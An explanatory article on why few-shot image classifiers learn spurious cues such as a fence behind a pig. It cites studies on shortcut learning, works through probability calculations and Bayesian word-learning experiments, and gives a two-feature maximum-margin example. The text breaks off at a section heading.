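# Spurious Correlations in Few-Shot Learning: Why Models Learn the Farm Fence Instead of the Pig

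## Few-shot classification and the example of the pig and the fence

In few-shot classification, a machine learning model must sort inputs, such as photographs or sound recordings, into classes after seeing only a few labelled examples of each. A spurious correlation is a pattern that accompanies a class in the examples but is not part of what defines the class. Such patterns are hard to avoid when there are few examples, and a model can learn them instead of the class.

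Suppose a model is given ten labelled photographs. Five are labelled "pig", and each shows a pig on a farm with a fence behind it. The other five are labelled "not pig" and show a forest path, a car park, a kitchen, a dog on a beach and a sheep on an open hillside, all without fences. The model can label all ten correctly by answering "pig" whenever a picture contains a pig, or by answering "pig" whenever it contains a fence. The two rules give different answers only for pictures of a pig without a fence or a fence without a pig, and the ten photographs include neither.

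| Photograph | Answer from the pig rule | Answer from the fence rule | Number among the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pig with a fence | pig | pig | 5 |
| No pig, no fence | not pig | not pig | 5 |
| Pig in a forest, no fence | pig | not pig | 0 |
| Sheep with a fence | not pig | pig | 0 |

If the test photographs come from the same sort of farm, the fence rule scores 100%, and the model's users have no reason to suspect a problem until someone tests it on a photograph of a pig among trees. This example is hypothetical, and the two rules are only the easiest to name among the many that fit ten photographs. But researchers have documented similar mistakes in real systems.

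### How few-shot classification works

"Few" usually means one to ten examples per class, though IEEE's *Few shot learning*, an overview of the field, extends the range to twenty. A modern network has millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and a handful of examples is too little to determine them. Every workable method therefore needs information from another source, which in image classification is mostly earlier training on a large labelled collection. The classes in that collection are called base classes, and those the model learns only later, from a few examples, are called novel classes.

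The earlier training produces a backbone, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers called its features. Pictures that the backbone treats as similar get similar lists. A small classifier can then use these lists instead of the raw pixels.

Each few-shot task has two sets of examples. The model learns the task from the support set, the few labelled examples, and then has to classify the query set, which contains other examples of the same classes. A task with N classes and K support examples of each is an N-way K-shot task, so the ten photographs make a 2-way 5-shot task. (It is a slightly odd one, since "not pig" covers everything else in the world. Benchmarks normally set named classes against each other, pig against sheep against goat.)

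Accuracy on a single task is an unreliable measure of a method because it depends heavily on which few examples the task contains. Benchmarks therefore report the average accuracy over thousands of tasks. Each task uses N novel classes chosen at random, with support and query examples drawn from each class. The model adapts to the support set, and its accuracy is the share of query examples it classifies correctly. Guessing would give an average accuracy of 1/N, which is 50% for two-way tasks and 20% for five-way tasks.

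The test classes do not overlap with the training classes. As IEEE explains, this stops a model from succeeding by memorising the categories. It does not stop a model from relying on fences, because the support and query examples of "pig" come from the same collection of photographs. If many of those photographs show farms, many of the examples in both sets will too.

Methods differ in what they change when the support set arrives.

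**A small classifier on frozen features.** The backbone stays as it is. The simplest version is the prototype classifier, which averages the features of each class's support examples. If f(x) stands for the list of numbers that the backbone produces for picture x, the prototype for "pig" is

p = ( f(x₁) + f(x₂) + f(x₃) + f(x₄) + f(x₅) ) / 5

and a query goes to whichever class has the nearest prototype, usually by squared distance. Adapting to a new task takes no training at all, only an average. The average covers everything that the backbone registers in the five pictures, so whatever the fence contributes to the features goes into the prototype along with the pig. Crude as this looks, it is a strong method. IEEE's overview reports that an ordinary classifier trained on all the base classes, followed by a nearest-average rule, matches or beats many methods that rehearse few-shot tasks during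 training, provided that the backbone and the data preparation are the same.

**Fine-tuning** adjusts the model's weights in small steps that reduce its error on the support set. Some methods first search for starting weights from which a few steps are enough (model-agnostic meta-learning is the best known). Others add a small number of new weights to a large model and adjust only those.

In in-context learning, a large pre-trained model, typically a language model, receives labelled examples in its prompt, followed by the new case, and its weights don't change. The same problem arises here as with the pig. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger language models do worse, points out that a prompt can hold only a finite number of examples and that other tasks may be compatible with all of them.

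### Core features, spurious features and shortcuts

A core feature is part of the class itself, such as the pig's snout, body, or ears. A spurious feature, such as the fence, appears with the class in some data but is not part of it. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious feature and works only while the correlation holds.

It helps to keep the last two terms apart. The fence is in the photographs regardless of which model is trained on them, but there is a shortcut only if a trained model relies on the fence. A model trained on photographs with a fence behind every pig may still identify pigs by their snouts. Usage varies in the literature. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), a study of the large image collection ImageNet, calls a correlated feature "spurious" only if the classifier has picked it up.

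*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) gives the standard account of shortcuts. It sorts decision rules by the data they work on. Many rules fail even on the training data. Others fit the training data but fail on new examples from the same source, which is overfitting. A shortcut works on both and fails only when the data change systematically. The intended solution also works after that change.

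Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate shortcut learning with a toy problem, telling stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this problem: classify by shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or classify by position. A small, fully connected network, in which every unit receives input from the whole image, did very well on new images with the same layout. When the researchers broke the link between position and class, it fell to random guessing because it had learned to classify by position. Nothing in the training images indicated that shape was the intended rule. Geirhos and colleagues add in a footnote that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position, could not have taken this particular shortcut. Whether a model takes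 a shortcut therefore depends on its design as well as on the data.

A set of images in which position and class disagreed broke the tie between the rules. An example is matching when the spurious feature agrees with the label (a fenced pig, or an empty field labelled "not pig") and conflicting when it does not (a pig in a forest, or a fenced sheep). The survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) expresses the same idea in terms of groups. If y is the class and a is the spurious attribute, each example belongs to the group (y, a). Two classes, each with and without a fence, make four groups, which are the four rows of the table above. The ten photographs all fall into two of these groups. The core rule and the shortcut give identical answers in both, so further testing within them cannot tell the rules apart.

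Ye and colleagues' formal definition describes the spurious attribute as non-predictive of the class. That is false for the ten photographs, where the fence predicts "pig" perfectly. The description makes sense only for some wider population of photographs, which somebody has to choose.

### What makes a correlation spurious

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other, so that it comes from chance or from another factor that causes both. The correlation between pigs and fences is spurious in this sense, because a farmer keeps the pigs and puts up the fence. But a spurious correlation can still be reliable. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of tides and bright nights. Neither causes the other, but the phase of the moon drives both, so a model that predicted the tide from the brightness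 of the night would do reasonably well.

The fence is evidence in the same sense. Suppose that half of all photographs in one district show a pig, and that a fence appears in 90% of the pig photographs and 10% of the others. A photograph with a fence then has a 90% chance of showing a pig, so a model that ignored the fence would lose useful information. In another district, pigs still appear in half of the photographs, but the sheep and cattle in the rest stand behind fences just as often. There, a photograph with a fence has a 50% chance of showing a pig, the same as a photograph without one.

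Something similar happened with chest X-rays. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia well on scans from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token that appears on the scan. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so the classifier could predict it fairly well by identifying the hospital, using little information about the lungs.

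Machine-learning researchers rarely use the statistical definition when they call a correlation spurious. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 papers on spurious correlations and recorded the objections raised in each. The most common objection, found in 126 papers, was that the correlation fails to generalise to new data. Others were that it is irrelevant to the task (104 papers), that it does harm (80), or that a person would not use it (53). Only 12 papers described the problem in causal terms. A paper could fall into more than one category.

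Bell and Wang also criticise the most popular of these grounds, that a correlation is spurious if it fails to generalise. Researchers who use this criterion seldom say what the correlation should generalise to. No rule holds for every conceivable collection of pictures, so without a stated range of conditions every correlation would count as spurious. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data and mostly reflects what the developer or user intended. One of their examples is a photograph from ImageNet's class "tench", a kind of fish, that shows a person posing with the catch. The person is irrelevant background only because the available labels include "tench" but not "angler".

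This seems right. If the program will only ever run on a camera at one farm, where only the pigs have a fenced pen, the fence rule is a good rule and perhaps more reliable than looking for snouts in the mud. The fence is spurious because the person who assembled the ten photographs wanted pigs recognised wherever they are, and nothing in the photographs shows that intention.

*Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark for spurious correlations, acknowledges that people use context too. It considers this a problem when the spurious feature alone is enough to trigger the class, with no member of the class in the picture. This useful test catches a model that answers "pig" for an empty pen, but it may pass a model that makes the equally serious mistake of missing a pig in the forest.

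### Related cases, and how far to trust them

The cow on the beach is a well-known counterpart to the pig in the forest. Networks that classify cows well on grassland fail when the cow is somewhere unusual, and Geirhos and colleagues use this as a leading example of a shortcut. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) measured the general weakness with pictures from twenty camera traps, which photograph passing animals automatically. Each trap stays in one place, so its background hardly changes, and pictures from a new trap test recognition against a new background. Later experiments have also measured the drop in performance in few-shot models. In a popular variant of the cow example, a classifier learns pasture for cows and desert for camels, though this is more often a teaching example than a reported result.

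Models also make the opposite error, reporting an animal when only its usual background is present. In March 2018 Janelle Shane, an optics researcher who writes about the mistakes of neural networks, described in Nautilus' *This Neural Net Hallucinates Sheep* how Microsoft's commercial image-recognition service reported sheep in photographs of empty green hillsides. She also collected cases in which software mislabeled sheep in unusual settings, as cats when they were indoors and as dogs when they were on a leash. Many of these came from a different captioning program, NeuralTalk2. The outputs are real, but the tests were informal, and Shane gives no count of successes and failures. Her explanation, that the system had learned "sheep" as a sort of treeless grassiness, is plausible, but she did not test it. The systems are also long out of date.

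ImageNet contains a clearer example of the fenced-sheep problem. In its training images, hummingbird feeders appear only in the class "hummingbird". *Spurious Features Everywhere* shows photographs of bees on a feeder that the classifier labels "hummingbird", so the feeder affects the prediction more than the bees do.

The best-documented case of this kind involves horses. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 images. One used Fisher vectors, an older technique, and the other was a pre-trained neural network fine-tuned on the benchmark. Both reached excellent test accuracy on horses. The researchers then computed heatmaps, which divide a classifier's output score among the pixels of the picture. The neural network's score came mainly from the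 horse and rider, but on certain images the Fisher vector classifier's score came mainly from the lower left corner, which contained a source tag, a small mark naming where the picture came from. About one fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and apparently nobody had noticed.

A heatmap alone would leave room for doubt, so Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the pictures. Cutting the tag out of horse images weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision considerably but left the neural network's virtually unchanged. Pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". These edits are equivalent to testing the pig and the fence separately, which makes this case much stronger than the sheep. The neural network also used a shortcut, relying partly on the padding at the edges of the image to recognise aeroplanes, because in those pictures it was mostly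 plain blue sky. Neither classifier was a few-shot learner, and the tag went unnoticed in a collection of thousands of images.

Two other stories need more caution. Writers often cite a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It existed, but its makers deliberately trained it badly to test whether people would spot the fault when shown an explanation of its answers. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* points this out while investigating the most famous story, in which an army trains a neural network to find tanks and discovers that it has learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

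The tank story probably never happened. The essay collects versions published since 1992, which differ on nearly everything, including whose tanks they were, whether the giveaway was the sky, the shadows or the way the film was developed, and how the army found out. None leads back to a report of the experiment. The most likely origin is a question from the audience at a talk on tank detection. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, recalled in 2013 that he had attended the talk about half a century earlier and had suggested that the network was merely separating bright pictures from dim ones, though he did not claim that anyone had confirmed it.

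The essay also argues that the story exaggerates the danger for present-day networks, because developers now routinely vary the brightness of training pictures and usually start from a network that has already learned to respond to edges and shapes. Both points are reasonable for a network that relies on overall brightness, but they are weaker for one that relies on a fence. Brightening a photograph doesn't remove the fence, and a fence consists almost entirely of edges, which the network has already learned to respond to.

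## Why a handful of examples cannot separate the pig from the fence

The ten photographs support the pig rule and the fence rule equally, so any tendency to learn one over the other has to come from the learner. Machine-learning researchers call a problem underspecified when several rules fit the available data equally well, as they do here.

### How many rules fit the same labels

Suppose a model may be shown m more photographs. Each could be a pig or not, so there are 2^m ways to label them, all consistent with the ten labels already given. For any single new photograph, such as the pig in the forest, exactly half of these labellings include the label "pig". A learner that gave every labelling equal weight would therefore put the chance that the photograph shows a pig at 50%. Another thousand labelled photographs would not help, because any photograph outside the thousand would still be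 labelled "pig" in half of the remaining labellings. Learning from examples works only if the learner starts out favouring some rules over others.

Most of these labellings are arbitrary patchworks that nobody would consider, but the troublesome ones are simple. *What do AI algorithms actually learn?* (Thesing, Antun and Hansen, 2019) gives the thought experiment of a person in a foreign country who hears the local word for "fire truck" whenever a picture of one appears. Every picture with a fire truck also has a small horizontal blue line, and no other picture has a line. The word could mean fire truck, horizontal blue line, blue line at any angle, or simply line. The learner is human, so the difficulty does not come from a defect in neural networks.

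A test may also expose some of the wrong rules and miss others. If the lines in the test pictures are green, a person who learned "blue line" will fail, but a person who learned "line" will still score 100%. Likewise, a picture of a pig behind a stone wall would expose a model that relies on wooden rails, but might not expose one that relies on any enclosure.

Let f be the intended rule and T the set of training images. Thesing and colleagues formally define a "false structure" as a rule g that agrees with f on every image in T but disagrees with it on at least one image outside T. The probability that f and g disagree on an image measures how much harm the wrong rule would do. Suppose half of all photographs show pigs, 80% of the pigs have a fence behind them, and 10% of the other photographs contain a fence. The pig rule and the fence rule then disagree on 15% of photographs.

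The paper also conjectures that ordinary training forces networks towards false structures because these are simpler than the intended rule. This claim about learners is much more doubtful, and the definition does not depend on it.

### The chance that a feature separates the examples

A feature separates the two classes perfectly if it appears in every pig photograph and in none of the others. Let a be the share of all pig photographs that contain the feature, and b the share of all other photographs that do. Someone now draws K photographs of each kind at random. The chance that all K pigs have the feature is a^K, and the chance that none of the K other photographs has it is (1−b)^K. The chance of both is

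a^K (1−b)^K = [a(1−b)]^K

A feature unrelated to pigs, such as whether the top left pixel is brighter than usual, behaves like a coin flip, with a = b = 0.5. Each added pair of photographs (one pig, one other) therefore cuts its chance of surviving to a quarter of what it was. Fences are more common near pigs, so the table uses a = 0.8 and b = 0.1 for the fence.

| Photographs of each kind (K) | Perfect separators expected among 1,000 coin-flip features | Chance that the fence separates perfectly |
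|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 72% |
| 5 | about 1 | 19% |
| 10 | about 0.001 | 4% |
| 50 | practically 0 | less than 1 in 10 million |

With one photograph of each kind, a quarter of irrelevant features look like perfect signs of a pig. With five of each, about one in 1,000 still does. If the features are independent, the chance that at least one of the 1,000 irrelevant features still looks like a perfect sign is about 62%. A learner can also answer "pig" when a feature is absent. Counting those features too doubles the numbers in the middle column.

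The number of photographs needed to eliminate irrelevant features grows slowly with the number of features. Five photographs per class reduce 1,000 coin-flip features to about one, ten do the same for a million, and fifteen for a billion. So pure coincidence is a serious problem with one to five examples per class, but a small one with twenty or more.

The fence remains predictive as the number of examples grows. In roughly one of every five tasks with five photographs of each kind, every pig in the support set would appear with a fence and no other photograph would contain one, so the pig rule and the fence rule would fit equally well. A benchmark that averages over thousands of tasks would include many such cases. With 50 photographs of each kind, the fence rule would almost never fit perfectly, since the sample contains on average ten pigs without a fence and five other pictures with one.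 But it still labels about 85 of those 100 photographs correctly, so whether a learner abandons it depends on how the learner weighs the exceptions.

### The best of many irrelevant features

A backbone describes a picture with numbers instead of yes-or-no features, and a number can correlate strongly with the labels without separating them perfectly. *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (Fan, Shao and Zhou, 2015) studies how strongly irrelevant numbers can correlate with an outcome by chance. It considers n examples, each with p features and an outcome that is independent of all the features. Every true correlation between a feature and the outcome is zero, but the correlations in the sample are not exactly zero, and with thousands of features some will be large. The largest is called the maximum spurious correlation.

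For single features that are uncorrelated with each other, Fan and colleagues show that n times the square of this maximum behaves like the largest of p squared draws from a standard normal distribution. When p is large, that quantity is close to 2 log p − log(log p), with natural logarithms. Keeping only the leading term gives a rule of thumb:

largest chance correlation ≈ √(2 log p / n)

With 1,000 features, this comes to about 0.53 for 50 examples and 0.26 for 200 (0.49 and 0.24 with the smaller correction term). With 200 examples, going from 1,000 features to a million raises the figure only from 0.26 to 0.37, so the number of examples matters much more than the number of features.

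The result assumes independent examples from one distribution and features that rarely take extreme values. It also assumes that n is large compared with the logarithm of p, which is far from true for a support set. For ten examples and 1,000 features, the rule of thumb gives a correlation of 1.18, but correlations cannot exceed 1. Fan and colleagues' simulation method for correlated features can also produce estimates above 1 in small samples, so they rescale them.

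For ten examples, it is better to use the exact distribution of the correlation. If a feature is normally distributed and unrelated to the labels, its correlation with ten labels will be stronger than 0.87 in either direction about once in 1,000 tries. So among 1,000 such features, on average one will match the labels that well by chance.

Classifiers usually combine features, which makes a good fit even easier to obtain. In one of the paper's examples, a standard selection method used gene activity measurements from 90 people to predict the activity of one gene. It picked 25 out of 47,292 measurements, and the fitted values had a correlation of 0.92 with the observed ones. Fan and colleagues call this "a remarkable fit", but to check whether it is better than chance, they propose comparing the correlation with the distribution of best fits that 25 measurements could reach if all 47,292 were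 irrelevant. A result below the 90th or 95th percentile of that distribution counts as a spurious discovery.

With ten photographs, a weighted sum of any nine numerical features plus a constant can reproduce any ten labels exactly, even labels assigned by coin toss, barring exact coincidences among the numbers. Backbones usually produce hundreds of features, so a perfect fit to the support set is no evidence that a classifier has learned to recognize the pig.

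### Sampling accidents and biased collection

The calculations above assume that each photograph is an independent draw from all the photographs that matter. When that holds, a fence behind all five pigs is a sampling accident, and more photographs from the same source will correct it because some will eventually show a pig without a fence.

Biased collection is a different problem. If a photographer takes every pig picture on one fenced farm and every other picture somewhere without fences, then a = 1 and b = 0 within that source, whatever their values elsewhere. The formula gives [1 × 1]^K = 1 for every K, so ten thousand photographs from this source can't separate the two rules any better than ten can. The remedy is to use a different source, or to search deliberately for pigs without fences and sheep behind fences.

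Many real collections fall between these cases because their photographs come in batches. The chance that every pig appears with a fence then depends almost entirely on the number of farms, not the number of photographs. Suppose that four farms in five keep their pigs behind fences. If a photographer takes one picture at each of five farms chosen at random, the chance that all five show a fence is 0.8⁵, or 33%. If all five pictures come from one farm, the chance is 80%, and it stays at 80% for fifty pictures or five hundred. With one picture from each of fifty farms, it falls to about 1 in 70,000.

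The ten photographs look the same in either case. Only knowing how they were collected can show whether to gather more or to look elsewhere.

In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when models are trained on coresets of biased datasets. A coreset is a small subset chosen so that a model trained on it performs nearly as well as one trained on everything. In the training data for Waterbirds, one of their ten datasets, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. By the counting formula, a random draw of five waterbirds and five landbirds would contain no conflicting example 60% of the time. With ten of each, the chance falls to 36%, and with fifty, to 0.6%.

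When Dharmasiri and colleagues trained classifiers on random subsets of Waterbirds, average accuracy stayed high even for very small subsets, but worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background, fell substantially. They kept the number of training steps fixed, so shorter training does not explain the fall. The most likely reason is that smaller random subsets contain fewer birds on mismatched backgrounds to learn from, while the correlation stays about as strong on average.

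Theliable way to choose the subset also affected its bias. The study measures bias by dividing the share of a class that has a feature by the share of the whole dataset that has it, then taking the highest result across all classes and features. With two classes of equal size, the maximum is 2, which the ten farm photographs reach. On a dataset of cars with accompanying objects, a random 10% subset scored 1.92. Keeping the examples that an earlier model had found easiest raised this to 2.0, and keeping the hardest ones lowered it to 1.54. Easy examples tend to be those in which the feature matches the class, and somebody who picks five clear, typical pictures of pigs for a support set may well be selecting such examples without noticing.

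Less bias in the subset did not always produce a better classifier. When trained on 40% of Waterbirds, classifiers had a worst-group accuracy of 30.2% with the easiest examples, 58.2% with random ones and 74.6% with the hardest. A subset balanced across the four groups reached 83.3%, but building it required knowing the background of every picture. On a dataset of celebrity photographs labelled by hair colour, the order was reversed, with 79.0% for the easiest examples and 38.3% for the hardest.

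Subsets of the hardest examples also did badly when they were very small, below roughly 10% of Waterbirds, even though they had the lowest bias. Balancing the groups did not fix this if the examples within each group were still the hardest available. Hard examples include mislabelled and very unusual pictures, which make up much of a small subset chosen this way. A pig in a forest is useful as a conflicting example only if the learner can make out the pig. The smallest subsets in the study were 2% of a dataset, still well above the size of a support set, so applying the findings to few-shot learning is an extrapolation.

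### Prior knowledge and the size principle

People learn words from very few examples, and psychologists have asked how this is possible when so many meanings fit. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, give an answer that builds on Tenenbaum's earlier work on concept learning. The learner has a set of hypotheses about what a word covers. Each hypothesis h has a prior probability p(h), which expresses how plausible it was before any examples, and a likelihood p(X|h), the probability of seeing the examples X if h is correct. Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

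p(h|X) ∝ p(X|h) × p(h)

If the examples are random draws from the things that the word covers, a hypothesis covering size(h) things gives each of them a chance of 1/size(h). For n examples that all fit the hypothesis, the likelihood is

p(X|h) = (1/size(h))^n

Xu and Tenenbaum call this the size principle. Among hypotheses that fit the examples, narrower ones gain probability relative to broader ones, and their advantage multiplies with each example. If a new word is applied to four Dalmatians in a row, the examples favor "Dalmatian" over "dog" as its meaning, because seeing only Dalmatians would be a suspicious coincidence if the word meant "dog".

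In the pig example, the principle favours the narrower hypothesis "pig behind a fence" over the intended "pig". If a share a of all pigs stand behind fences, each fenced pig in the examples multiplies the odds in favour of the narrower hypothesis by 1/a. K fenced pigs multiply them by (1/a)^K, the inverse of the a^K in the counting formula. Five fenced pigs therefore favour the narrower hypothesis by a factor of about 3 if a is 0.8, and by 32 if a is 0.5. Suppose that a learner initially considers "pig" 100 times as plausible as "pig behind a fence", and that half of all pigs stand behind fences. Five fenced examples reduce that lead to about 3 to 1, and the seventh makes "pig behind a fence" the more plausible hypothesis.

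The five photographs without pigs do not change this. In the model, a negative example eliminates any hypothesis that includes it, but none of the five contains a pig or a fence, so "pig", "pig behind a fence" and "anything with a fence" all survive. "Pig behind a fence" wrongly rejects the pig in the forest, as the fence rule does, but correctly rejects the fenced sheep, which the fence rule accepts. Between "pig" and "anything with a fence", the size principle favours whichever covers fewer pictures, regardless of which one the photographer meant.

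So only the prior can favour "pig". Xu and Tenenbaum show why the prior matters by imagining a learner that gives equal prior probability to every possible set of objects. The smallest set that fits the examples then always contains only those examples, so the learner would apply the word "pig" to the five pigs it had seen and to no others. A useful prior must put most of its weight on relatively few hypotheses. An English speaker who reads the label "pig" already has such a prior, but a classifier that receives only a class number has to get one from its design or its earlier training.

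### Tests with adults and children

Xu and Tenenbaum tested the account by teaching people invented words such as "fep". In their first experiment, 22 university students saw one or three labelled pictures and then picked out the other feps from 24 test pictures of animals, vegetables and vehicles. If the examples were Dalmatians, the test pictures included two more Dalmatians, two other dogs and four other animals. Two further experiments gave the task to groups of 36 three- and four-year-olds, using toys. The table shows what share of the objects at each level people accepted, averaged over the three subject areas.

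| Learners | Examples | Same narrow kind (Dalmatians) | Same everyday kind (other dogs) | Same broad kind (other animals) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | one | 96% | 76% | 9% |
| Adults | three of one narrow kind | 95% | 16% | 1% |
| Children, first group | one | 85% | 31% | 3% |
| Children, first group | three of one narrow kind | 83% | 13% | 3% |
| Children, second group | one, named three times | 96% | 40% | 17% |
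| Children, second group | three of one narrow kind | 94% | 6% | 0% |

Every meaning that fit the first Dalmatian also fit the second and third, yet adults became far less willing to extend the word to other dogs after seeing all three. Hearing the word more often does not explain the change in the second group of children, who saw terriers instead of Dalmatians, because they heard it three times in both conditions. Varied examples had the opposite effect. After three different dogs, adults extended the word to 91% of the other dogs and only 4% of the other animals, and after three different animals, they extended it to 87% of the remaining animals.

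These experiments support the size principle, but they do not directly test a background feature like the fence. The model's hypotheses came from a tree of nested categories, which the researchers built from the students' ratings of how similar the objects were. A meaning such as "dog on a lawn" was not in the tree, so its prior probability was zero. The correlation between the model's predictions and the adults' choices was 0.89, and it rose to 0.99 when the researchers gave extra prior weight to everyday categories such as "dog".

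Other psychologists dispute the Bayesian explanation. In *Learning words in space and time*, Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011) attribute the narrowing to attention and memory, since people who see three Dalmatians side by side can compare them and notice what they share. When the researchers showed the pictures one at a time, the effect reversed, and people extended the word more widely after three Dalmatians than after one. In *Non-Bayesian noun generalization in 3- to 5-year-old children*, Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues (2014) also reject the Bayesian explanation for young children.

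Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, ran 12 online experiments with 50 participants each to find the source of the disagreement. They found a large effect, about 1.2 standard deviations, with Xu and Tenenbaum's procedure and a small reversal with that of Spencer and colleagues. The two procedures also differed in the order of the trials, which turned out to explain the conflicting results. When people saw the single examples first, the narrowing appeared whether the pictures were shown together or one by one. When the sets of three came first, it vanished or reversed, perhaps because people still had the earlier Dalmatians in mind when they saw a single one. Goldberg, Emberson and Treves (2015), in *Experiments test whether sequential vs. simultaneous presentation (1) or identical exemplars (2)*, also found the narrowing with both kinds of presentation. The effect in adults therefore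 looks reliable, although it is sensitive to how people understand the task.

How people think the examples were chosen also affects what they infer. In a further study by Xu and Tenenbaum, the experimenter either chose all three examples or chose one and asked the learner to find two more. Learners who found the extra examples themselves picked similar ones, but did not narrow the word's meaning. The model predicts this because such examples are not random draws from the word's meaning, so the likelihood becomes 1 for every hypothesis that fits and the smaller hypotheses lose their advantage. Lewis and Frank, in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, repeated the comparison in five experiments and found the same effect, though it was weaker.

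The same reasoning applies to pigs that all come from one farm. The fence is in every picture because of where the photographer stood, so a person who knew this could treat five fenced pigs as no better evidence than one that the label means "pig behind a fence". A few-shot classifier normally receives the pictures and labels without any record of how someone chose the pictures.

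## Why the learner settles on the fence, and what a counterexample changes

The pig rule and the fence rule both fit the ten photographs, but training produces only one classifier. Inductive bias is whatever determines which rule a learner ends up with when several fit the same examples. It comes from things like how the classifier measures distance, the size of the numbers that describe a picture, and the order in which training changes the weights. A model with two numbers per picture shows some of these effects and is small enough to work out by hand.

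### The pig and the fence as two numbers

Suppose a backbone describes each picture by two numbers, (pig, fence). The pig number is 1 if the picture contains a pig and −1 if it doesn't. The fence number is 3 with a fence and −3 without one. The fence is the stronger signal because it runs across the whole picture, while the pig may be a small shape in the middle. The five pig photographs are then all (1, 3), and the other five are (−1, −3).

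A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results:

score = w₁ × pig + w₂ × fence

A positive score means "pig". Any weights for which w₁ + 3w₂ is positive label all ten photographs correctly. The pig rule (1, 0) and the fence rule (0, 1) both meet this condition. So does (−1, 1), under which a pig in the picture lowers the score.

The maximum-margin rule is the one whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training example. In terms of weights, it has the smallest w₁² + w₂² among the rules that score every pig at 1 or more and every other picture at −1 or less. A wide margin is a sensible thing to want, since a small change to a photograph is then unlikely to change the answer. It is also roughly what ordinary training produces. When a linear classifier can separate the examples perfectly, gradient descent (repeated small steps that reduce the error)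 with the usual loss functions moves it towards the maximum-margin rule, as Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur explain in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020). For the ten photographs, that rule is

w = (0.1, 0.3)

The pig rule's boundary lies 1 unit from the nearest photograph, the fence rule's 3 units, and the maximum-margin rule's about 3.16 units. The maximum-margin rule relies mostly on the fence and slightly on the pig. It gives a pig in a forest, (1, −3), a score of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 and classifies it as not a pig. It gives a sheep behind a fence a score of 0.8 and classifies it as a pig.

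The prototype classifier draws the same boundary. Its prototypes are (1, 3) for pigs and (−1, −3) for the other class. The squared distance from the forest pig is 36 to the pig prototype and 4 to the other.

These mistakes appear only when the fence number is well on the opposite side of 0 from the pig number. If a hedge or a deep shadow brings the fence number to 0, a pig scores 0.1 and the classifier still accepts it. The classifier accepts a pig whenever the fence number is above −1/3, so someone who tested it on pigs in front of hedges and half-hidden fences would find nothing wrong.

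### Adding one unfenced pig

Now replace one of the five fenced pigs with a pig in a forest. The weights must satisfy two conditions:

w₁ + 3w₂ ≥ 1 (fenced pigs, and pictures with neither pig nor fence)

w₁ − 3w₂ ≥ 1 (the unfenced pig)

Adding the two inequalities gives w₁ ≥ 1, and the smallest weights that satisfy both are w = (1, 0). One photograph has therefore removed the fence from the rule. It would do so even if the training set had five hundred fenced pigs, because the maximum-margin rule depends only on the examples nearest the boundary.

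The prototype classifier changes much less. The fence number of the pig prototype falls from 3 to (3 + 3 + 3 + 3 − 3)/5 = 1.8. A photograph's score is half the difference between its squared distances from the two prototypes, and a positive score means it is nearer to the pig prototype. The forest pig scored −16 before. Its squared distance is now 4.8² = 23.04 from the pig prototype and 4 from the other, so its score is (4 − 23.04)/2 = −9.52. The classifier still rejects it, even though this photograph is one of its five labelled pigs.

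| Picture | Maximum margin, ten matching examples | Maximum margin, one unfenced pig | Prototypes, ten matching examples | Prototypes, one unfenced pig |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pig with a fence (1, 3) | 1 | 1 | 20 | 19.28 |
| Pig, fence signal unclear (1, 0) | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 4.88 |
| Pig without a fence (1, −3) | −0.8 | 1 | −16 | −9.52 |
| Sheep with a fence (−1, 3) | 0.8 | −1 | 16 | 15.28 |
| No pig, no fence (−1, −3) | −1 | −1 | −20 | −13.52 |

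Averaging keeps most of the fence because most of the pigs still have one. If a share q of the support pigs have a fence and none of the other pictures do, the forest pig's score is 2 − 18q². This is positive only when q is below one third, so at least four of the five pigs would have to be without a fence.

A better remedy is to make fences equally common in both classes. If four of the five pigs and four of the five other pictures show a fence, both prototypes have a fence number of 1.8. The prototypes then differ only in the pig number, so the fence doesn't affect the answer. With a prototype classifier, photographing the sheep and goats on the same farm as the pigs is therefore more useful than finding one pig in a forest.

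### What the two-number model leaves out

A real backbone doesn't represent the pig and the fence as one clean number each, and a network that adjusts its own features can draw curved boundaries. The two-feature model also takes its features as given, though they come from earlier training. Its most important omission for the counterexample is the details particular to each picture.

Suppose each of the ten pictures also has a number of size 3 for a detail no other picture shares, such as the exact pattern of leaves around the unfenced pig. With nine matching pictures, one unfenced pig and no constant term in the score, the maximum-margin weights on pig and fence become about 0.32 and 0.17. The unfenced pig in the support set scores exactly 1, as required, but its leaves contribute 1.18 and its pig and fence numbers contribute −0.18. A new unfenced pig among different leaves therefore scores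 −0.18, so the classifier rejects it.

If the private numbers have size 1 instead of 3, the weights are about (0.79, 0.06) and the new unfenced pig passes with a score of 0.62. Whether one counterexample is enough therefore depends on how easily the learner can memorise it. With a backbone that produces hundreds of numbers per picture, the learner can easily memorise ten pictures.

### Networks that use only the simplest feature

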